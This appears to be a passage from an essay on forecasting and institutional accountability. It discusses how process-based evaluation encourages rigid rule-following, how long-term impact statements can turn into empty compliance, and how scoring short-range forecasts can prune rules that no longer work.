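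Following the rules can also protect people who know that the rules have stopped working. An analyst who turns out to be wrong can say that she did what anyone would have done, but only if she followed standard practice. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) distinguish two errors in changing conditions: sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. A forecaster judged only on her methods has a strong incentive to stick too closely.

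Rules about long-term effects are especially vulnerable to misuse and empty compliance. Opponents of building projects already use environmental assessments to delay construction on weak grounds, even though people can often find out within a few years whether such an assessment was right. A posterity impact statement covering the next century could run to hundreds of pages and meet every requirement without influencing the decision.

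An organisation can slow the decay of its process rules by giving staff some questions that resolve within a year, scoring their accuracy, and dropping any rule that is no longer associated with better forecasts. In Tetlock's experiment, individuals judged on both accuracy and methods were about as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone, so adding process rules needn't do much harm. Because this tests the rules only on questions like those the organisation can score, it can't reveal a rule that works for next year's elections but fails for an unprecedented catastrophe.
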